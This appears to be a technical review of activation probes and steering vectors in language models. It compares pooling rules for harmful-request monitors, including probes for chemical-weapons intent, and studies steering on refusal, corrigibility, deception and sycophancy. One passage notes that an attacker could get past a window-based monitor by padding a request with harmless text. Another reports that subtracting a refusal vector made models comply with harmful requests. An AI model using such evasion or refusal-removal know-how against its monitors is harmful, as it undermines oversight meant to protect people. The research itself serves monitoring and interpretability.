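Taking the maximum score across tokens avoids dilution, but false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts will trigger a false alarm.

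Kramár and colleagues' results show both problems.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a decaying average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in scoring | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum of rolling attention windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
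| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The decaying average halves the weight with each step back, and its highest value in the prompt becomes the score. If the noise is independent between tokens, this smooths only as much as a plain average of three tokens, so the score still reacts to brief spikes. MultiMax takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up. All the probes except the two linear ones first pass each activation through a small neural network.

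On long prompts, the ordinary attention probe in Kramár and colleagues' results raised no false alarms and missed 88% of the attacks, as expected from dilution. This contradicts their description of the probe as raising too many alarms on such prompts.

The rule they selected combines attention with windows. Within each run of ten tokens it computes

window score = Σ exp(q · y(t)) · (w · y(t)) / Σ exp(q · y(t)),

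where y(t) is the output of the small network and both sums cover only those ten tokens. The probe then keeps the highest window score. Text outside the window doesn't enter the denominator, so a million tokens of code can't dilute the request. A single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum, because it has to share the window with its neighbours, although a query that strongly favours that token can still let it dominate.

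The ordinary attention probe also works when trained on long prompts, missing only 1.34% of long attacks. The softmax can therefore handle long texts if the query learns to be selective enough. But training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute, and the rolling version did almost as well without it.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. In a resampling test, the selected rule had a lower overall error than the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. The rule was statistically tied with a design from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs. AlphaEvolve also produced designs that take a maximum for each head.

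The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a service where nearly all requests are harmless, but the ranking would change for someone who cares more about catching every attack. The weighting also explains how the attention probe could miss 88% of long attacks and still have an overall error of only 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected rule.

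The test also favors windows, because each long attack contains one short, unbroken request. In conversations that become harmful over several turns, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks. On public datasets where the test texts resembled the training texts, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of about 0.98 and did at least as well as the rolling and maximum versions. Those versions are meant for cases where text length changes between training and testing, and there is little reason to use them when it stays the same.

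The MultiMax results show that changing the rule between training and scoring is risky. During training, an attention probe can give a harmless token a high value of w · y(t) without raising the loss, as long as the query gives that token almost no weight. MultiMax drops the query, so the high value causes a false alarm. Sadeghi and Becker saw a milder version of this problem when they took a direction from averaged vectors and scored texts by the maximum. This method never beat their last-token probe. But a mismatch isn't always harmful. The rolling attention probe scored with MultiMax missed 1.73% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.85% of long harmless prompts.

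### Requiring more than one alarming word

A single word can cause a false alarm even in a short text. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a question about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Softmax, attention and the maximum can all make the result depend on one word, whereas the mean weights every position equally.

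He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, looked for a rule between these extremes. They wanted to detect requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without flagging legitimate scientists, who use the same vocabulary. Their method has three steps:

1. Score every token with a linear probe and average the scores over each run of 16 tokens.
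2. Take the eight highest of these averages and average them again.
3. During training, add a penalty for harmless texts in which the window scores vary a lot, with more weight on the high-scoring windows.

The penalty applies only to harmless texts because a harmful conversation may contain a request at the beginning and details much later, with ordinary text in between. A penalty on such conversations would train the probe to ignore real evidence.

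He and colleagues compared the rules on requests about chemical weapons. They scored them by AUROC with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the low false-positive rates that a deployed monitor needs.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of rolling attention windows | 70.11% | 68.03% | 72.41% |
| Softmax over 16-token windows | 78.93% | 73.45% | 76.41% |
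| Mean of the top 8 windows | 80.96% | 75.52% | 77.60% |
| Top 8 with the variance penalty | 81.68% | 76.22% | 78.14% |

The full method beats softmax in all three models, though on Llama its 2.75-point gain is about the size of the standard deviation of its own results. The paper's best-known figure is a 35.55% relative improvement in the share of harmful texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate, which would raise a detection rate of 50% to about 68%.

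The rolling attention rule, which worked very well in Gemini, did worst in the study by He et al. Their texts were much shorter, averaging about 3,000 tokens, and the harmful ones often contained evidence in more than one place. This is another reason to test a pooling rule before using it in a new application.

He and colleagues argue that averaging the top eight windows forces the probe to find several pieces of evidence. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the windows overlap. Each token belongs to 16 consecutive windows and adds a sixteenth of its score to each, so the top eight can all contain the same extreme-scoring token. To require separate pieces of evidence, the rule would have to choose windows that don't overlap. The benefit may instead come from smoothing over 16 tokens and from averaging the top eight windows, which, unlike softmax, doesn't let the single best window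 dominate training.

On the high-stakes datasets from McKenzie et al., where texts average about 300 tokens, the full method gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points over softmax and trailed the best rule by up to 1.4 points. He et al. suggest that the short texts and looser definition of harm leave less sustained evidence. Long expert discussions full of technical terms still cause false alarms because every window looks suspicious. An attacker could also lower the window averages by mixing harmless text into a request.

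In these experiments, reading the MLP output instead of the residual stream raised the score for chemical weapons by 12 points on Llama, several times the gain from a better pooling rule.

### Which direction is left to steer with?

Weighting positions gives one score per text, but steering needs a vector. With fixed weights, softmax or the maximum, the only direction in the probe is w. An attention probe also has a query, which only sets how much weight each token gets, so w is the natural choice for steering because it separates the classes.

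The difference is visible in the derivative of the probe's score with respect to the vector at one position:

∂score/∂h(t) = weight(t) · [ w + (w · h(t) − score) · q ].

The first term changes what the token contributes. The second increases the probe's attention to the token if it scores above the text's average, and decreases it if it scores below. Moving along the query q can therefore raise the probe's score without making any token look more like the property. The language model doesn't contain this query, so there is no reason to expect this part of the edit to change its behaviour as intended.

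A probe with several heads has several w vectors, and adding them up ignores that each was trained on the tokens its own query selects. A probe with a neural network before the pooling, like those for Gemini, has no single direction because its derivative changes from token to token.

Bajwa and Poesio steered with w from an attention probe. They averaged w over three seeds and rescaled it so that a strength of 1 moved the average negative example to the average positive one. They then measured how far steering shifted the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether a text showed the behaviour. For deception and high-stakes conversations, the difference in means computed from mean-pooled activations had a larger effect than w. For sycophancy, only w had an effect that grew steadily with steering strength on both test sets.

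This may be because the attention probe learned its direction mostly from the answer word, while the mean-pooled vectors included many words that were the same in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with a direction read only at the last token, so it isn't clear whether the learned weights were necessary. A researcher could also discard w but keep the learned weights, use them to average the vectors in each text, and take the difference between the class means. The resulting vector would still come mainly from the tokens the query weighted most, but it would not favor dimensions that vary little within a class, as the classifier does.

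## Does a position that detects well also steer well?

A position that detects well often doesn't steer well. A probe works if the two classes look different at the position it reads, but a steering vector has to change something that later layers use. For example, after the final layer, the vector at the question mark in the France prompt (position 12) might perfectly separate questions about France from questions about Spain. Editing that vector can't change the answer, because the model then computes the next token from position 17 alone.

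A position can also detect well but steer poorly at lower layers, where attention could still carry an edit forward. In Ma and Rui's couplet experiments, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but steering there had no effect at any layer.

Most methods read activations at one set of token positions and edit at another. The read positions then affect steering only through the direction they produce, and a direction that separates the classes well can still steer poorly.

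### Separating the classes and moving the model

Part of a probe's accuracy can come from cancelling noise, as in the earlier example of two tokens with signals of 1 and 0 and a noise correlation of 0.9. The same arithmetic applies to two dimensions of one vector. The best probe direction is proportional to (1, −0.9) and separates the classes by 2.29 standard deviations, compared with 1.00 for the first dimension alone.

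Suppose later layers respond only to the first dimension. A steering vector of length 1 along the probe direction moves that dimension by 0.74, and the rest of the vector changes something unrelated. The tilt more than doubles the separation but makes the steering vector about a quarter weaker.

Sadeghi and Becker measured this trade-off along a continuous family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ₁ − μ₀),

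where Σ is the within-class covariance. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for the covariance, and as λ grows the direction turns into the difference in means. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

They read at the last token of a labelled answer or review, and edited from the last prompt token onward. For truthfulness, they measured how far steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences.

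The table shows where each role worked best, in multiples of τ. A range covers values of λ that were indistinguishable from the best one in the data.

| Concept | Model | Best probing | Best steering | Best probing, matched texts | Best steering, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1–3 | 316 | 1–3 | 100–316 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 100–316 | 1–3 | 100 |
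| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.3–1 | 3–10 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 32 | 32 | 100–316 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 32 | 3–10 | 32–316 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 10–32 | 3 | 10 to difference in means |

The best direction for steering was always closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was. In a sweep over ten depths, this was also true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means.

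How much this weakens steering depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the answer margin only 21 to 64% as far as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means (99 to 111%), and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better still.

The "matched texts" columns come from a control in which probe and steering texts share a format. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker read at the last token of the steering prompt, where the edit begins. This lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025 in all three models. In LLaMA, the difference-in-means vector still had a larger effect (1.04 instead of 0.85 in log-odds) with half the side effect. In Qwen, its effect fell from 0.59 to 0.35, a larger drop than the smaller side effect would explain. So a worse position for detection gave a better steering vector in one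 model and a worse one in another. The control also shortened the reviews from 120 words to 24, so the position was not the only change.

Reading and editing at the same position didn't make the two directions similar for sentiment, but they nearly coincided in another experiment. Sadeghi and Becker read at the last prompt token of trivia questions, took the direction from questions the model could answer to questions it couldn't, and edited from that token onward. They then measured the share of uncertain wrong answers that changed to "I don't know". The difference in means raised this share by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, and the best probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18.

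Bajwa and Poesio found a sharper conflict between detection and steering when they compared ways of fitting a direction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For high-stakes conversations, they read all content tokens and either averaged or weighted them. They then edited every token of a harmless transcript and asked the model whether the situation was high-stakes. A shift of 1 means steering moved the model's yes-or-no answer by as much as the usual gap between its answers for low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts.

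| Direction | AUROC | Shift at a strength of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean-pooled | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means, mean-pooled | 0.737 | 1.34 |

The steering ranking is the exact reverse of the detection ranking, but the two columns describe different vectors. Bajwa and Poesio ran the probes at layer 20 and refitted each direction in layers 6 to 10 for steering. They had chosen those layers because the difference in means worked well there, which gives that method some advantage. The table therefore compares methods for making a vector, not the same vectors on two tasks.

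On one set of deceptive replies, the probe and steering layers overlapped. The mean-pooled difference in means had an AUROC of 0.992 there, but steering with it at a strength of 2 shifted the model's judgement by only 0.046.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

A tilted probe direction should still have the right sign. Its dot product with the difference in means is always positive, so if the model responds only to the difference in means, steering with the probe direction pushes the model the same way but more weakly, and the tilt can't explain a reversed effect.

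Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found reversals in difference-in-means vectors. They tested five concepts in the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. They read each head's output at the final token of a question with an answer attached, which is the answer letter in the multiple-choice tests. They then added the vector to the head's output at every position.

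For each of the 15 pairs of model and concept, the study steered every head whose vector had an AUROC above 0.85 (0.80 for truthfulness). It tried strengths from −200 to 200 and dropped those that broke the output. Validation questions were used to pick the three vectors that moved the model most strongly in the intended direction and the three that moved it most strongly in the opposite direction. All 90 vectors were then measured again on test questions. Many of the reversed vectors had a high AUROC but consistently steered the model the wrong way. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, and every increase in strength made the model choose the wealth-seeking answer less.

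This search shows that reversed vectors exist in every pair, but not how common they are, because Torop and colleagues kept only the three strongest of each kind. The search also covers only attention heads. The residual stream at a layer sums the outputs of many heads, so reversed and normal contributions may partly cancel there.

One possible cause, which the experiments don't test, is that some heads counteract a concept. Such a head would be most active when the concept is present, so its output would detect the concept well, but adding more of that output would suppress the concept. Another possible cause is that a vector read at an answer letter has a different effect on the ordinary words where the method also adds it.

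Torop and colleagues check a vector's sign without generating text. They steer one head and record how the outputs of later heads change at the last token of the question. If those outputs move away from their own concept vectors on average, the steered vector is probably reversed. This rule classified 81% of the 90 vectors correctly.

They then used it to correct Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers the best-detecting heads with the same sign. Flipping the sign of the suspect heads improved results in 27 of 30 experiments on generated text, by 0.9% to 138%. When the aim was to raise Gemma's share of truthful answers, ordinary ITI left it at 0.71, and the corrected version raised it to 0.82.

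When the aim was to make Gemma less truthful, ordinary ITI raised the share of answers scored as truthful to 0.75. This may not be another reversal, because broken answers alone could account for the rise. The test penalises them by counting them as truthful, and the tuning allowed up to 5% of answers to break. The corrected version of ITI lowered the share to 0.65.

### How pooling rules compare as steering vectors

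These studies varied the direction or the attention head. Agarwal varied the read positions themselves, using the same 19 pooling rules and 17 concepts as in the detection benchmark, PoolBench. The pooling rule affects only how the vector is read, so the results can't show where to edit. The steering measure is

(N_steered − N_baseline) / T,

where N is the number of tokens in the generated text that a trained classifier assigns to the concept, and T is the total number of tokens. If steering raises the count from 20 to 30 in 500 tokens, the score is 0.02.

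Two of the three best rules for detection steered poorly. One weights tokens by the model's attention and the other is based on ITI, and both had effects near or below zero on Llama and Gemma. Agarwal found that uniform averages were more consistent across detection and steering. The hierarchical mean, which ranked first for detection, beat the last token by only 0.0004 on Llama.

Agarwal warns that differences of 0.005 to 0.015 between rules are barely distinguishable from noise in the generated text. The results for depression on Llama suggest that they are even harder to distinguish than this warning implies.

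| Pooling rule | AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1.000 | +0.004 |
| Norm-based mean | 1.000 | −0.120 |
| One random token | 1.000 | −0.075 |
| Mean of last 16 | 1.000 | −0.131 |
| Mean of last 8 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Mean of last 4 | 1.000 | −0.038 |
| Last token | 0.998 | −0.075 |
| First token | 0.502 | −0.049 |

The first seven vectors detect depression almost perfectly, but six of them made the generated text less depressive. Reversed steering could explain this, but some of the drop may come from disturbing the model in any direction, because the first-token vector, which contains no usable information about depression, also lowered the score by 0.049. Agarwal singles out the first three rules as consistent, yet their scores differ by up to 0.124.

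These scores don't help in choosing k. For frustration on Llama, the score is +0.003 for the last token, −0.022 for the last 4, −0.025 for the last 8, −0.008 for the last 16 and −0.004 for the whole passage. Most of these values are within or close to the noise, and they follow no trend.

Agarwal concludes that the models' representations limit steering, whatever the pooling rule. The choice of layer may also limit it, because the layer was chosen for detection. On Llama it is layer 31, which leaves almost no later computation for an edit to affect, so vectors from layer 16 might have steered better.

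### Changing a judgement and changing a reply

Whether a vector steers well also depends on what the researcher measures. Bajwa and Poesio asked the model to judge transcripts, and they also had it write replies while they edited every token of the prompt and reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave the replies separate ratings from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence.

For high-stakes conversations, the difference-in-means vector that shifted the model's judgement by 1.34 raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. The vector made the model describe a harmless conversation as high-stakes but did not make the model's own replies much more high-stakes.

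The two measures differed even more for sycophancy about arithmetic. Steering with the attention probe's direction raised the model's judgement steadily, up to 0.77 at a strength of 2, but hardly changed what it wrote. Steering with the mean-pooled difference in means at a strength of 1 moved the judgement the wrong way, by −0.92, but raised the rating of the replies from about 1 to 9.42. Mean-pooled probes were also the worst detectors of sycophancy in this study.

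The attention probe's advantage for steering sycophancy therefore applies to judgements but not to replies. However, the jump to 9.42 is weak evidence for the averaged vector, because it comes from 24 replies and appears at only one strength. Coherence at that strength was 4.17, down from 9.21 at half the strength. Bajwa and Poesio also did not compare the ratings with human ratings.

The study never steered with the last-token (k = 1) difference in means, its best detector of sycophancy, partly because last-token pooling had detected high-stakes conversations poorly in earlier work. We therefore can't tell from its results whether k = 1 would also have produced the best steering vector.

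### Choosing k by the behaviour

Probe accuracy is the right criterion for k when the goal is a probe. For a steering vector, the k to choose is the one that best changes the target behaviour on held-out prompts. A practical comparison looks like this:

1. Fit one vector for each read window, such as the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, on the same examples.
2. Keep the layer and the edit positions fixed, so that only the read window differs.
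3. Compare the vectors at the same side effect on neutral text. A raw strength of 1 can be a much harder push for one window than for another.
4. Try both signs, and include a random direction to see what any push of that size would do.
5. Measure the behaviour in the form that matters, together with coherence. If the aim is less sycophantic replies, score replies.
6. Choose k on validation prompts, and test the winner once on new ones.

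Testing five windows at five strengths and with two signs takes 50 runs. Torop and colleagues report that generating replies to the corrigibility questions takes one and a half to three minutes per run on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. At that rate, all 50 runs would take between one and a quarter and two and a half hours, not including scoring the replies.

Scoring multiple-choice answers takes only two to four seconds per run, but it is a safe first screen for the windows only if the scores match the results from generated text for the behaviour in question. In the sycophancy experiment, a screen based on the model's own judgement would have discarded the only vector that changed its replies.

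## How many prompt positions should be edited, and how strongly?

The number of edit positions and the steering strength can't be chosen separately, because edits at different positions add up.

### How edits at several positions add up

Suppose a researcher adds a · v after layer l−1 at every position in a set E. If the attention weights stay as they were, one head in layer l changes what it adds at the last position n by

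Σ α(n, i) · a · v · W, over all positions i in E, which equals a · A(E) · v · W.

Here A(E) is the total attention weight that position n gives to the edited positions. The vector v and the matrix W are the same for every term, so only this total matters. If position n is in E, v also reaches the next layer along the direct path, regardless of the heads' output.

Suppose that in the France prompt, one attention head at position 17 places 0.50 of its attention on the start-of-text marker, 0.20 on "France", 0.05 on position 17 itself, a combined 0.05 on the other four closing template tokens, and 0.20 on the remaining tokens.

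| Edit positions | Summed attention | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Last token (17) | 0.05 | Yes |
| Last five tokens (13–17) | 0.10 | Yes |
| "France" (11) | 0.20 | No |
| All but the first token (2–17) | 0.50 | Yes |
| Whole prompt (1–17) | 1.00 | Yes |

The summed attention isn't proportional to the number of positions edited. Four extra template tokens add 0.05, while the start marker alone adds 0.50. Editing the whole prompt always gives 1, because attention weights sum to 1.

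The running sum keeps v at each edited position, so attention heads in later layers read it again with their own weights. The gap between 0.05 and 1 can therefore recur in each of those layers.

When only the last few tokens are edited, a strength tuned on short questions may be too weak for long documents, at least for the part of the effect that travels through attention. If a head spread its attention evenly, the last five tokens would get 5% of it in a 100-token prompt and 0.5% in a 1,000-token prompt. Editing the whole prompt avoids this drop because the edited tokens get all of the attention at any prompt length.

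*ReFT* (2024), an older method, trains small edits to a model's activations and applies them at the first p and last s positions of the prompt, with p and s fixed in advance. Every later token can attend to the first p positions, and the last s include the final prompt token, whose activations the model uses directly to predict the first output token. Because p and s don't grow with the prompt, the edited positions' share of attention can shrink as the prompt gets longer.

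### Do the attention weights stay fixed?

The derivation assumed that the edit leaves the attention weights alone. In a simplified head, with no normalisation and no position encoding, this is partly true. The head scores position i by the dot product q · k(i) of the last position's query and that position's key, then applies softmax to the scores. Adding v everywhere shifts every key by the same vector δ, so each score becomes

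q · (k(i) + δ) = q · k(i) + q · δ.

The extra term is the same for every position, so it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same number, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) derives this for bias terms, constant vectors that some models add to all keys or values. A constant added to the keys has no effect, while one added to the values shifts the head's weighted sum of values by that same constant.

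If the edit also shifts the query by ε, however, each score gains a term ε · k(i), which varies with the key. Editing the last position can therefore redirect its attention, even in this simplified head.

Editing a single earlier position has no such cancellation on the key side. If the edit raises the score of a position with a weight of 0.05 by 2, the weight becomes

0.05 · e² / (0.05 · e² + 0.95) = 0.28.

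If the edit lowers the score by 2, the weight falls to 0.007. An edit at one position can therefore increase or nearly eliminate its own effect.

In real models, the cancellation also fails when the edit covers every position, partly because of normalisation. Before attention, a model such as Llama divides each vector by its root mean square, r(i). The added vector therefore becomes a · v / r(i), which is smaller where the original vector is long, so the keys no longer shift equally. The shifts in the values are scaled in the same way, so the summed attention becomes a sum of α(n, i) / r(i). If the start marker's vector were 50 times as long as the others, its attention of 0.50 would count for only 0.01, and leaving it out of the edit would hardly matter.

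A strong edit also shrinks the original part of each vector after normalisation. If the edit doubles the length of every vector, the original part of each query and key is halved, so the original part of each score falls to a quarter. A gap of 4 between two scores, which means a 55-fold difference in attention, becomes a gap of 1, or a 2.7-fold difference. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes the general rule that multiplying all scores by a positive factor makes attention more or less concentrated. This flattening, which the terms containing v may offset, is one way a strong edit at every position could make a model less able to use the information in its prompt.

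Rotary position encoding, which Llama and Qwen use, is the other reason. It rotates pairs of dimensions in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The shift in the score then depends on the distance n − i:

q · R(n − i) · δ,

where R is the rotation. Take a pair of dimensions that turns by 0.1 radians per token, and suppose q and δ have length 1 and point the same way in it. The score rises by 1 at the last token and by 0.54 ten tokens back, and falls by 0.99 thirty tokens back. Pairs that rotate very slowly give nearly the same shift everywhere. The values aren't rotated, so this changes the weights in the sum but not the vector they multiply.

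### Steering through values rather than scores

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested how much these changes in attention matter for refusal. They computed difference-in-means vectors from harmful and harmless prompts for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding the vector at every prompt and reply token made the models refuse nearly all of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting it made them comply with 80 to 85% of 100 harmful ones.

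Then they froze parts of the computation. At each new token, they ran the model on the same text without steering, saved its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run at every layer. They froze the values in the same way. Two further tests, one for the values and one for the MLPs, removed only the vector's direct contribution and kept its effects from earlier steered layers. The table gives the resulting loss in steering performance, averaged over the three models and two sets of requests.

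| Part of the computation | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 8.83% | 3–15% |
| Attention values frozen | 64.00% | 47–96% |
| Direct contribution to the values removed | 47.00% | 17–86% |
| Direct contribution to the MLPs removed | 45.17% | 23–76% |

Holding the attention weights fixed is a fair approximation for these vectors. In Llama, freezing the weights raised the share of harmless requests that the steered model did not refuse from 3% to 14%. Freezing the values raised it to 99%, which undid the steering almost completely.

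However, Cheng and colleagues edited every position, which is where the shifts in the keys come closest to cancelling. Attention weights may matter more when a researcher edits only the last token or a word in the middle. They also tested only one behaviour and one steering layer per model.

More summed attention to the edited positions doesn't always mean more of the behaviour, either, because it strengthens heads that work against the steering along with those that help. Cheng and colleagues found one such opposing head in Gemma. When they translated its contribution into vocabulary tokens, the result made no sense until they flipped the sign, and then words about harm appeared.

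### How much strength each set of positions tolerates

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a usable range of strengths for each choice of positions, with the maximum being the smallest factor at which most outputs begin to turn corrupted or incoherent. They used difference-in-means vectors at their original length, so a factor of 5 adds five times the average difference between the two classes.

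| Edit positions | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

The last prompt token tolerated steering 10 times as strong as the whole prompt did in Gemma, and 16 times as strong in LLaMA. A gap this large is plausible, since the summed attention in the example head differed by a factor of 20. But the ratios are rough, because Gao and colleagues set one limit per model although they steered at two layers in each, and all the values are round. They used a language model to judge corruption in replies of at most 32 tokens. It agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 outputs, which is reliable enough for this purpose.

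Two other effects probably help a single token to tolerate a factor of 50 or 80. Its direct path reaches only the first word of the reply, and one strange word need not make a judge call the whole reply corrupted. The effect also levels off. Suppose the original vector has a root mean square of 1, and v is at right angles to it with a root mean square of 0.2. After normalisation, the part along v is

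0.2a / √(1 + (0.2a)²),

which is 0.71 at a = 5, 0.995 at a = 50 and 0.998 at a = 80. Beyond a certain strength, the next layer reads almost the same vector however hard the researcher pushes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for a transformer's next-token probabilities as the strength grows.

The row for output tokens is harder to explain. Editing the reply directly affects nearly every generated token, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out for continued steering in general, whereas editing the prompt affects those tokens only through attention. Yet the reply tolerated edits 10 to 16 times as strong as the whole prompt did, so direct effects on generated tokens can't explain why editing the whole prompt is so destructive.

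Editing the prompt and the reply together did more damage than their separate limits would suggest. If each edit used up a share of a common tolerance, the combined limit would be about 4.5 in Gemma (1/(1/5 + 1/50)) and 4.7 in LLaMA. Gao and colleagues set it at 3 in both models.

### A fair comparison

An experiment that compares edit positions at equal strength mostly measures the total strength of each edit across the tokens it covers. Gemma's limit is a factor of 5 when the edit covers the whole prompt and 50 when it covers only the last token. Comparing the two at a factor of 5 therefore tests the last-token edit at a tenth of its limit, while comparing them at 50 tests the whole-prompt edit at ten times its limit.

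Gao and colleagues deal with this by dividing each range into 25 steps. In Gemma, one step is 0.2 for edits to the whole prompt and 2 for edits to the last token. This is much better than using equal strengths, but it matches the edits only at the strength at which most outputs break, far above any useful setting. As strength rises, the share of outputs that express the concept typically peaks and then declines, while corruption keeps increasing. Two edits with the same breaking point can still do different amounts of damage at half that strength.

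It is safer to match the damage directly at a level the application can accept. Suppose a researcher wants more formal replies and gets these results on 200 validation prompts (the numbers are invented).

| Edit positions | Strength | Formal replies | Corrupted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 4 | 3% | 0% |
| Last token | 20 | 30% | 4% |
| Last token | 40 | 46% | 16% |
| Whole prompt | 1 | 20% | 2% |
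| Whole prompt | 2 | 40% | 8% |
| Whole prompt | 4 | 55% | 35% |

At a strength of 4, the whole prompt seems to win by 55% to 3%. Now suppose the application can accept 4% corrupted replies. The last token reaches 30% formal replies at that level. For the whole prompt, 4% lies a third of the way from 2% to 8%, so a straight line between the two measurements gives

20% + (40% − 20%) / 3 = 27%.

The whole-prompt edit had a large lead but now trails by three points, which is within sampling error for 200 prompts. A researcher would then run the whole-prompt edit at a strength of about 1.3 to check the interpolated value.

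Each set of positions needs its own range of strengths, wide enough to run from a negligible effect to clear damage. The validation prompts should be about as long as the real ones, since the total attention on a few fixed positions depends on prompt length. A finer measure of side effects, such as KL divergence on neutral text, can replace the corruption measure.

### Editing the examples, the question or both

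*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* also uses its maths problems to compare four places to apply the language vector: the tokens of the six English examples, the single token at the boundary after them, the question, and the whole prompt. These are the average accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 12 languages, with the layer and strength tuned separately for each language and choice of positions.

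| Edit positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| English examples | 64.78% |
| Boundary token | 63.19% |
| Question | 63.89% |
| Whole prompt | 63.69% |

Editing the examples makes sense because they are the part of the prompt in the wrong language. The question is already in the target language, so moving it further in that direction may not help. But the evidence for this ranking of positions is weak. The best and worst positions differ by 1.59 points, which is only 16 of 1,008 answers (84 questions in each of 12 languages). Editing the whole prompt was best or tied for best among the four options in seven languages, while editing the examples was best or tied in six.

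The search also put the boundary token at a disadvantage by trying the same strengths (0.5, 1, 2 and 3) for every set of positions. If a single token needs a much stronger edit than a whole prompt, as the limits from Gao and colleagues suggest, the highest strength was too low for it. Its result is also only slightly better than the 62.43% from random vectors.

The mean-pooled language vector's overall score of 65.87% is higher than any row in the table because it uses a different position for each language. The paper reports choosing these settings on validation data, yet in all 12 languages the reported score equals the highest test score among the four positions. That would be surprising with only 83 validation questions per language, and choosing positions by their test scores would give exactly 65.87%. A single setting for all languages, which edits the examples at layer 5 with a strength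 of 1, scored 63.00% and leaves much less room for selection on test scores.

### Different strengths at different positions

The methods described so far steer every edited position with the same strength. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that steering a model with a written instruction is different, because the instruction can change activations strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others. Its method gives each position its own coefficient, fitted so that the steered activations resemble those the instruction produces.

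*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) sets the strength from the token's own activation. Let ρ be the token's projection on the steering direction, scaled to length 1, and m a boundary between unwanted and wanted values. One of its methods moves a token along that direction by

2a · (m − ρ) if ρ < m, and by 0 otherwise.

With m = 3 and a = 0.5, a token at ρ = 1 moves by 2, one at ρ = 2.8 moves by 0.2, and one at ρ = 5 does not move. The method can run on all tokens or only on those in the reply.

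Such rules avoid pushing tokens that already have the property, so they may do less damage than a fixed vector. The number of positions still matters, though. If every token of a long prompt starts at ρ = 1, each one moves by 2, which is the same edit as adding a fixed vector of length 2 at every position. The strength a therefore needs tuning for the set of positions being edited.

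## Must steering continue on every generated token?

Many steering methods add their vector at every token of the reply. A researcher can instead edit the last prompt token, and perhaps the first few tokens of the reply, then generate the rest without steering. Whether that is enough depends on how the edit reaches later tokens and how quickly its effect fades.

### Two ways for one edit to last

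An edit at position 17 of the France prompt changes cached keys and values that every later token can attend to. Tokens that attend to them store slightly different keys and values, so the edit also affects later tokens indirectly.

The edit can also change the words the model generates. If it makes a model open with "Sorry" instead of "Sure", "Sorry" becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Erasing the edit from the cache would not undo this, because an unsteered model is also likely to continue "Sorry" with a refusal. But if the steered model opens with the same words it would have used without steering, the edit cannot affect later tokens through those words.

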